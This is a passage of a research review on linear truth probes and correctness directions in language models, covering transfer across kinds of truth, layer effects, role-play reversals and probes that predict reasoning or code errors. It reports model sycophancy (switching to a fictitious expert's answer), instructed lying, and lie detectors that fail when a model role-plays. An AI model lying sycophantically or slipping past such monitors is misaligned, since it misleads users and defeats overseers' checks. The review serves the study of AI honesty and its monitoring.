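To test the probe in practice, Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question. Of these answers, 55.29 percent were correct. The probe classified 80.26 percent of the answers as true, and 64.06 percent of those were correct. These figures imply that about 20 percent of the rejected answers were correct, and that the probe accepted 93 percent of the correct answers but rejected only about 35 percent of the wrong ones.

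### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer over a wider range. They collected five kinds of true and false statement:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
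| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | A judgement that a described action is, or is not, wrong |

They added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions from MMLU and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a made-up biography of an expert who favours a particular answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer, which happened 8.5 percent of the time. In the honest comparison, the expert favours the model's original answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

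For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows. The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies.

Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie.

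These two low scores mean different things. The sycophancy result is a plain failure because the probe did not detect that the model had switched away from its own answer, even when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly. In the expectation-inverted set, the labels are the reverse of literal truth, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 and one that tracked the user's expectations would score 1. The probes scored 0.55, so they tracked neither cleanly. A probe trained on this set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which means it tended to rank false statements above true ones, as expected from its reversed labels.

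Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains, and it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain. They conclude that a general direction exists even though training on one domain doesn't find it. On their account, the latent space contains truth directions of every degree of generality, and a probe trained on one domain learns a mixture of them.

The joint probe is better evidence for a direction that separates all the labels than for a general concept of truth. It was trained on examples of both kinds of lie, so its success on them doesn't show that it transfers to new material. It must also rank false statements above true ones after the "dishonest person" prompt, which a direction for literal truth would not do. Ying and colleagues warn that even a detector trained on many kinds of deception may miss new ones.

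### Why angles between probes can mislead

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, and treat a value near zero as a sign that the probes measure unrelated things. Ying and colleagues found values near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs where a probe trained on one domain worked almost perfectly on the other. For instance, the probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth.

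Ordinary cosine similarity counts every axis of the latent space equally. In Llama-3.3-70B, hidden states have 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation in these data lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two weight vectors can differ greatly along the other axes without their scores differing much, because hidden states hardly vary there. Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

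cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probes' weight vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test set. Suppose a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3), and the data have variance 100 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second, and no covariance. The ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes disagree. The Mahalanobis version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the second axis, where their weights have opposite signs, contributes little to either probe's score.

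Across pairs of domains, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is unsurprising because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If two probes score the same texts alike and one of them separates true from false, the other will too. The measure can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, since it requires a probe already trained there. The main lesson is that a right angle between two directions, measured the ordinary way, is poor evidence that they are unrelated, although a small angle is evidence that they are related.

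### Removing the shared directions

To find directions that work on only some domains, Ying and colleagues removed the general ones. They trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the hidden states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. This gave five general directions at right angles to each other. The accuracy of the first alone ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on a test in which a model lies about insider trading.

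They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on single domains. These probes were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others. Bürger and colleagues had found a hint of such structure. After they projected out g and p, probes trained on statements joined by "and" still transferred to joined statements on other topics.

In another experiment, Ying and colleagues erased the information that a linear probe could use for one kind of truth and retrained probes on the others. Each new probe was still perfect on the kind it was trained on, but it transferred to only some of the other kinds. The failures depended on both the kind that was erased and the kind used for training. The kinds of truth therefore seem to share directions in overlapping groups.

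The general direction did worse than the specific ones at steering. Ying and colleagues used an 8-billion Llama model and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These shifts change the odds by about 5 and 7 percent. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. They helped most on questions where the model already favoured the correct answer, and had almost no effect where it favoured the wrong one.

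Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The choice of test could also explain the difference, because all the questions were factual, whereas the general direction also reflects sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general one did. The directions might rank differently on a test of whether the model resists a mistaken user.

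Some of the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods seems to arise when developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. In the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on the non-ethical kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.59 and 0.62 respectively. Qwen models showed the same drop only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily. They propose that this change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is a correlation, though, and even 0.74 is not a strong result.

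### Layers, counting and sums

All these transfer scores depend on where in the model one looks. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements that take different numbers of steps to check:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France |
| One fact with "not" | The city of Paris is not in Australia |
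| Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

Probes were nearly perfect on single facts from layer 4 onwards. But the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated facts from layer 4 to layer 10, so they ranked almost every false negated statement above the true ones. They began to rank negated statements correctly in the middle layers.

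The same change occurs in Llama-2, where p is longer than g in early layers and shorter in later ones. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each vector accounts for. At layer 7, p accounted for about 38 percent and g for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in the closely related Llama-3-8B, each accounted for about 33 percent. In later layers, g dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage the model passes through while processing a statement.

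Arithmetic and counting became separable in much later layers than single facts did. Yet at layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three tasks about city facts. Sums and city facts have little obvious surface similarity, so this is some of the best evidence for a direction that covers both recalled and calculated truths.

Transfer to harder statements was much worse. The probe for single facts largely failed on statements that required counting within lists of five cities. Poulis and colleagues also trained a probe on lists of two, where comparing two facts is enough. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The hidden states therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction.

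The models' activations may not contain any information about whether a three-operation sum is correct. A probe trained on two-operation sums had an AUROC below 0.65 on three-operation sums, and in one prompt format even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59. The wrong answers were at most 10 away from the right ones, so a rough estimate wouldn't always be enough to detect them. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers, so we don't know how often the models had worked out the result. Harder statements were also longer, and the largest of the four models had about 9 billion parameters.

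### Instructions and unusual wording

Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement about cities and "Answer:" after it, probes trained on this format were almost at right angles to those trained on the bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy on the question format, with sharp drops at some layers for single facts and large gaps for counting. This loss supports the finding because ordinary angles alone can mislead, as the Mahalanobis results showed.

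Transfer between tasks often improved within the question format. The average AUROC of probes trained on one-operation sums and tested on city facts rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and probes trained on two-operation sums, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. This may be because the final hidden state now encodes the answer the model is about to give, as Marks and Tegmark found for prompts that ask for a label. "Correct" is the same answer for a sum as for a city fact, so a probe for that answer should transfer easily.

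Typing errors and odd word order can also weaken the separation between true and false statements. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements in ways meant to keep their content, by adding typos, rearranging sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements and reversed the labels. Unlike most researchers in this area, they trained new probes on each altered set. A drop in AUROC therefore can't be explained only by a change in the direction, because retraining could have found the new one.

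On simple statements in an 8-billion Llama model, the original AUROC was at least 0.96. It fell as the altered text became more surprising to the model, as measured by perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the statement. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The same decline appeared on MMLU and two other question sets, and in all four families of models. It was steeper when Haller and colleagues asked the model itself whether the statement was true. The decline also remained when they used only MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so ignorance of the facts can't be the whole explanation.

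They conclude that models hold shallow knowledge tied to familiar wording, but the results don't fully establish this. Typos can destroy the name on which a statement depends, and machine translation can introduce errors, so some altered statements may no longer have matched their truth labels. The experiment does show that a probe validated on clean sentences needs a separate check before anyone uses it on messy ones.

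### What comes earlier in the conversation

Most truth probes use the hidden state of the final token, which works less well when the relevant statement came earlier. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations with an assistant. In two models with 8 billion parameters, probes trained on the bare statements transferred well to conversations that ended with the lie, but very poorly when small talk followed the lie. Training on short conversations instead of statements didn't help.

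Ichmoukhamedov and Martens greatly improved transfer from short to longer conversations by ending each one with the same instruction to consider whether it contained truths or lies. An instruction to count letters also helped, though less, so some of the benefit came from giving every prompt the same ending. The last hidden state after small talk probably contains little about the earlier lie, and the closing instruction brings that information back. If so, the direction may still have worked at the end of the lie itself. They also centred the hidden states separately for each topic and format, which removes shifts that would make a fixed threshold less accurate. A detector used on a single new conversation wouldn't have that advantage.

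Earlier text can also change what a later statement's position ought to be. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise before each test statement. For example, the text might call it correct or incorrect that December is in New York's winter, and then state that New York's days are shortest in December. A probe could reasonably ignore the premise, take it as given, or weigh it by how plausible the model finds it. But an unrelated premise, or one made of random letters, shouldn't matter. They measured the error as

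error = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |p(h; q) − p(h)|

where p(h) is the probe's probability that statement h is true, q is a relevant premise, and q′ is an irrelevant one. If a relevant premise raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.9 and gibberish raises it to 0.75, the error is 0.5.

The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant ones often changed their output too. Schouten and colleagues also moved the hidden state of a premise along the truth direction. Their results suggest that the position of the following statement changed to match, so these models seem to use the direction when they draw conclusions from earlier text. This complements Marks and Tegmark's intervention, which changed the model's verdict on the altered statement itself.

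The largest changes occur in role-play. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 yes-or-no questions, each with both answers. They trained a probe on the model's hidden state at "yes" or "no" to predict whether the answer was factual. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The probe's direction now ranked wrong answers to basic science questions above right ones.

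This direction may have represented the expected answer, which is usually the true one. To rule that out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were factually true. They tested it during two scripted conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which the model talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new direction still ranked answers to general questions correctly, but its ranking reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation.

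The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives its accuracy in percent:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The factual answer about a model's consciousness is disputable, but the chakra conversation gave the same result with less ambiguous questions. A lie detector built on this direction would fail just when the model had started to say false things about the conversation's topic. Checking it on general facts wouldn't reveal the problem, because those answers still look normal.

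The reversal occurred whether the model's side of the conversation was scripted from another source or written by Gemma itself. When two characters argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped with each change of speaker. A long story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect, and a story about a conscious model with Gemma's name had only a modest one. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the hidden states follow the role the model is playing, rather than a lasting change in what it knows. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Larger models may therefore have truth directions that are more consistent across negation but less stable over a conversation.

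These reversals seem to conflict with Bürger and colleagues' finding that their detector worked well on role-played lies. The roles may account for the difference. An estate agent who hides a termite problem knows about the termites, so the model has to keep track of the truth to play the part. A character who sincerely claims to be a god has no hidden knowledge. No experiment here compares the two kinds of role directly, but the distinction would fit both results.

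### A sentence that no probe can classify

More training data could fix many of these failures, but one kind of error would remain. Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, adapts a result of the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences. Any truth probe will misclassify the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe classifies it as false, the sentence is correct and therefore true, and if the probe classifies it as true, the sentence is incorrect and therefore false.

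Scores between 0 and 1 help with the classic liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", but they don't solve the problem. If the liar sentence's degree of truth is x, it should also be 1 − x, and x = 1/2 satisfies both. However, any score would misclassify a sentence that says its own score is below 0.5. If the probe scores it below 0.5, the sentence is true but classified as false. If the probe gives it 0.5 or more, the sentence is false but classified as true. The probe could abstain, but that would leave a sentence with a definite truth value unclassified.

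Jansma tried the attack on a small Qwen model with a probe that had classified 94 percent of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly. The probe's scores on the paradoxical sentences were erratic, though it classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly. The proof doesn't depend on these scores, so the demonstration adds little to it.

Despite its title, the argument applies equally to a direction, a curved boundary, a larger neural network, or a panel of human fact-checkers faced with the sentence "The panel will mark this sentence false". It rules out a probe that is right about every sentence in a language that can describe the probe, but it doesn't limit how accurate a probe can be on cities, sums or medical advice, where sentences don't refer to the probe's verdict. Jansma accepts this and still considers truth probes useful, noting that undecidable statements have not seriously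 harmed mathematics.

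## Does a model represent whether its own answer is correct?

A model represents to some extent whether its own answer is correct. Researchers can often predict from its hidden states whether an answer will be right, even before the model starts writing it. For factual questions, a single direction is enough, and it also works on new subjects, but it is nearly useless for math word problems. Probes can also predict whether a long chain of reasoning will end in a wrong answer. In a careful recent test, however, they were no better than a rule based only on length at finding the step that caused the error.

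### Before the model answers

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, gave open-ended questions to six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, then let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. They found a direction by taking the difference between the mean hidden state for questions the model got right and the mean for those it got wrong, and scored each new question by the position of its hidden state along that direction.

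They fitted the direction on TriviaQA and tested it on held-out trivia and five other sets of questions. Three of these ask for the country of a city, the birth year of a notable person, or the country that won an Olympic event. A fourth has simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the last is GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The AUROCs were:

| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Simple sums | Medals | GSM8K |
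|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |

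In five of the six models, the direction worked better on cities than on the trivia it came from. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a reasonably good direction, and 2,560 worked as well as the full training set of nearly 50,000.

A direction like this might only pick out questions that look easy. To test that, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings of the question text, which are lists of numbers that summarise it. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, so they contain nothing about the model that has to answer. The classifier that did best on new subjects beat the direction on TriviaQA in five of the six models, but it transferred badly, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71 on cities and 0.34 to 0.53 on simple sums. The hidden states therefore seem to contain something about what the particular model knows. The models' stated confidence was usually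 a worse predictor than the direction too, although for the 70-billion-parameter Llama it was better on simple sums (0.913 against 0.835).

The trivia direction hardly worked on GSM8K, and fitting it on more trivia made no difference. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised the AUROC to 0.678 at most. A direction fitted on GSM8K itself classified about two thirds of the problems correctly, compared with half for the trivia direction. So the hidden state contains a little information about whether the model will solve a word problem, but most of it is not along the trivia direction.

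Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetical correctness have different directions. Arithmetic itself can't explain the failure on GSM8K, because the trivia direction works on simple sums. Another possibility is that, by the end of the question, a model has already recalled which country a city is in but has not yet worked out a problem that takes several steps. The six models solved only 11 to 44 percent of the GSM8K problems. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) reports 84.9 percent for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, which wrote about 265 tokens per answer and took a majority vote over several attempts. The six models were probably answering with little or no written working, so the failure may not apply to a model that writes out its reasoning first.

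As with truth directions, a good ranking does not guarantee a usable threshold. In Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.840 on city questions, but it classified exactly half of them correctly when using the threshold from TriviaQA. Fitting both the direction and the threshold on city questions raised accuracy to 77.4 percent.

Any direction of this kind is computed from the question alone, so it can predict whether the model will answer correctly but can't identify a particular answer as wrong. It gives the same score whether the model goes on to answer "Paris" or "Rome". Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues accept that one could call it a confidence direction. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" usually scored near the low end. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One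 of its high-scoring mistakes was giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

### While the model is reasoning

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict from a reasoning model's hidden states whether an answer it had written partway through its reasoning was correct. Such probes learn from worked problems with known answers. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a more general signal and found it using a guessing game without mathematics.

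In the game, a user asks an assistant to rewrite a paragraph so that it meets a secret rule, such as "include a dash", and replies +1 or −1 to each attempt. Jiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these conversations, based on 50 rules. In each one, the assistant eventually works out the rule and gets every later paragraph right on the first try. They took the first paragraph after this discovery and split it at the token that satisfies the rule, such as the dash in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". They then fed the conversations to Qwen3-8B and calculated the difference between the mean hidden state after that token and the mean before it, averaged over the conversations.

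The dash is meant to mark the point where the model's success becomes assured. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where the value of a given point is the expected future reward from it. At layers 21 and 22, the axis separated the two parts of the paragraph for 25 new rules with an AUROC above 0.95. But the tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so this test can't show whether the axis measures success or just position. The tests on other material are more informative.

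Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt 455 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and then asked it, "Do you think your answer is correct?" Hidden states lay further along the axis when the model replied "yes" than when it replied "no". The order reversed when the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't just track the word "yes". The hidden states just before the reply also separated problems on which the model was usually confident from the others, with an AUROC above 0.75. During the reasoning, the position along the axis dropped sharply just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach.

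Steering along the axis changed the same behaviours. Steering toward high value made the model backtrack less and write more often that its answer would be right. On programming problems, it also produced shorter solutions with fewer comments. Steering toward low value led to more backtracking and long, rambling comments. The model evidently uses this direction, or something close to it, to determine whether to carry on.

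All of this concerns the model's belief that it is succeeding, which can be wrong. In a test with 225 programming problems, the axis tended to rank correct programs above damaged versions, but the details fit poorly with the idea that it represents correctness. The gap between correct and damaged versions was largest, at 1.05 standard deviations, when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the lines of the program. It was 0.69 when they replaced the variable names with single letters. Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to distinguish from correct code. Yet a bug changes what a program does and consistently renaming variables doesn't, so an axis for correctness should have shown a larger gap for bugs than for renaming.

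A further experiment suggests that the axis represents something closer to expected approval. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to prefer a certain word, such as "grapefruit", using direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the model then read a preferred word as its own choice from a list, that word lay highest on the axis 36.2 percent of the time, up from 21 percent before training. Telling a trained model to use its preferred word in the names of functions and variables also made it write shorter programs with fewer comments, as steering had done, even though such names don't affect whether a program works.

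### Finding the step that went wrong

A probe that predicts a wrong final answer would be much more useful if it could also locate where the reasoning failed. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can do this on two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 35,854 hard mathematics problems and about 144,000 attempts by each model.

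They first needed a definition of the step that ruins an attempt. A wrong line isn't enough, because a model may notice the mistake and recover. They therefore restarted the model from many points in each failed attempt, usually eight times per point, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. Call this success rate V at step t. The best rate still available at that step or any later one is

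V*(t) = max of V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

and the decisive step is the first at which V* is 0.1 or less. Here is an invented example, in which step 0 is the problem before any reasoning:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful restarts out of 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| V* | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

After step 1 every restart fails, but the attempt itself recovers at step 2, so the decisive step is step 3. In some failed attempts, which Subhnil and colleagues call capability gaps, V* is already at or below 0.1 at step 0, which suggests that the problem was too hard for the model. In others, which they call near misses, V* never falls that low, and the model could still have succeeded at the end. Fewer than half of the failed attempts had a realistic chance of success at the start.

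Subhnil and colleagues' main probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states of all the steps so far, so it could detect patterns that a single direction would miss. It predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the written text, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that only an advantage of 0.05 would count as evidence that a probe was using the hidden states, and the probe's advantage was smaller than that in both models.

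The probe was also worst at detecting the failures where a warning would be most valuable. In the 8-billion model, it gave at least a 50 percent chance of being correct to 81 percent of the attempts that a single step had ruined, and to 47 percent of near misses. Overall, its probabilities matched how often answers were right, but because most attempts were correct, it could be well calibrated on average and still miss many failures.

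Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to find the decisive step, using completed attempts in which they had already located it. They compared the probe with a rule that uses only the number of steps. Decisive steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 percent of the way through for the 4-billion model and 75 percent for the 8-billion model, so the rule always picks the step at the same late fraction. A guess counted as right if it was within two steps of the decisive one. For the 4-billion model, the probe was right 46.3 percent of the time and the rule 46.9 percent, and the probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging several probes beat the rule by 2.6 points, but only under one of two training schemes. For the 8-billion model, they tested only a probe trained to estimate success rates, which was right 40 to 43 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the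 rule.

These results don't rule out a signal in the hidden states that is too weak, or too badly measured, to beat a guess. The labels come from a small number of restarts, so some are probably off by a step or more, and Subhnil and colleagues think this noise is the main limit on the scores. In about half of the attempts, they also took the hidden state meant to represent the final step from an earlier step. And the outcome probe did give a lower probability of success at the decisive step than at steps in similar positions, at least in the 8-billion-parameter model.

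Even an accurate prediction that a model will fail may not help it recover. Luo and colleagues interrupted Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models partway through mathematics problems and had them write a question about what they were missing. In most of the experiments, a second copy of the same model answered. Before the reply arrived, a probe on the model's hidden states from before and after the question predicted how often the model would reach the right answer. The probe's Brier score, the average squared error of its predictions, ranged from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. But if 90 percent of answers were right, always predicting 0.9 would score 0.09 without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When Luo and colleagues used the probe to decide when to intervene, the interventions ruined correct attempts about as often as they fixed incorrect ones.

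### Choosing among finished answers

A direction that reads the answer as well as the question can, in principle, separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used this to choose among the options in multiple-choice tests, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 50 labelled questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and recorded the hidden state at the end of each question followed by one candidate answer. After scaling every hidden state to length one, they computed

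d = average over questions of [h(correct answer) − mean of h(wrong answers)]

For a new question, the method picks the candidate whose hidden state lies furthest along d. The best layer was always between 56 and 70 percent of the way through the model.

Subtracting the hidden states for wrong answers is essential. Armstrong and colleagues also tried subtracting the hidden state for the question without an answer. This gave a very consistent direction, but in the three smallest models it picked the right answer only 26 to 35 percent of the time, when chance is 25 percent. The direction mostly captured whether an answer was present, which doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

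Their baseline picks the answer that the model gives the highest probability per token. The next table compares the two on ARC-Challenge and also shows the gain on TruthfulQA from a direction fitted on 50 of its questions.

| Model | ARC, by probability (%) | ARC, by direction (%) | TruthfulQA gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 61.1 | 41.9 |
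| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4 | 66.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48 | 80.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 59.0 | 51.7 |

These are large gains for a method that needs only 50 examples and one dot product per answer. But the baseline scores each answer separately, which is a weaker test of a model's knowledge than having it choose from all the options. The gains on TruthfulQA need particular caution because its questions invite popular misconceptions and the correct answer is often a denial. A direction derived from 50 such examples could therefore favor answers that are worded as denials. The direction from ARC-Challenge can't have picked up that bias, and it improved TruthfulQA scores by only 4.8 to 12.9 points in the three smallest models.

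Armstrong and colleagues also used the direction to judge answers one at a time, without comparing them to the alternatives. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on 1,999 pairs of a question and an answer, the AUROC was 0.693, against 0.578 for the model's probability. Correct answers scored 0.034 higher than wrong ones on average, but scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.048. If both groups follow bell curves, then

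AUROC = Φ(0.034 / (√2 × 0.048)) ≈ Φ(0.50) ≈ 0.69

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In other words, a random wrong answer beats a random right one about three times in ten. That is far too often for the direction to serve as a detector on its own, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

These answers came from the test, not the model. The direction therefore shows that a model's hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones it is given, which makes it closer to a truth direction than to a measure of the model's own correctness. Armstrong and colleagues ran one experiment on answers that a model had written. The model produced five answers to each TriviaQA question, and they used the direction from ARC-Challenge to choose among them. This gave 35.3 percent correct, slightly below the 36.0 percent from taking the model's most likely output. A perfect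 choice among the five would have given 46.7 percent. They attribute the result to the difference in format, since the model wrote whole sentences and ARC-Challenge has short phrases. They propose fitting the direction on answers in the same style but haven't tested this.

Transfer between tests was uneven as well. In the three smallest models, the ARC direction raised accuracy on world history by 7 to 22 points but lowered it by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. Orgad and colleagues had found something similar in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), an early study of probes for a model's errors. Their probes transferred between tasks that draw on similar skills, such as recalling facts, but failed on tasks of a different kind. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several notions of truthfulness rather than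 a universal one.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this pattern by arguing that models store different kinds of correctness separately. Their evidence is that directions fitted on ARC-Challenge, on biology questions from MMLU and on TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in three of the five models. But their own results undermine this argument. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine similarity below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 points, while the biology direction didn't raise it at all. The biology direction was fitted on a few dozen examples at most, and noise in such a small sample pulls cosine similarities toward zero. Ying and colleagues' truth probes also transferred despite being nearly at right angles.

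### Programs, where tests decide

Code avoids disputes about what counts as a correct answer, because one can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which a direction picked the correct program out of four candidates 41 to 63 percent of the time. To see how much this result depended on how they found the direction, the researchers tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, training data, benchmark and model. The four models they used had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

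Using difference in means instead of principal component analysis was the only choice that gave better results on both benchmarks. The best place to read the hidden state depended on the benchmark. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external software libraries, averaging over all the program's tokens gave 71 to 77 percent, compared with 48 to 54 percent for the last token alone. On HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, the last token gave 65 to 75 percent, compared with 50 to 64 percent for averaging.

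The training data mattered even more on BigCodeBench. Averaged over all the settings, directions fitted on BigCodeBench's own programs were right 52 percent of the time. Directions fitted on MBPP+, another set of programming problems, were right 35 percent of the time, and those fitted on tasks generated entirely by a language model were right 22 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing among four. On HumanEval, the figures were 50, 43 and 42 percent.

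Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the training pairs were too messy. Each pair consisted of the benchmark's reference solution and a language model's failed attempt, which could differ in algorithm, layout and variable names as well as in correctness. A direction derived from these pairs could even have separated reference solutions from model-written code. So they made cleaner pairs by introducing one small bug into each correct program, for example by changing a + b to a − b or deleting a statement. They kept the altered programs that failed their tests, which gave them nearly 28,000 for BigCodeBench.

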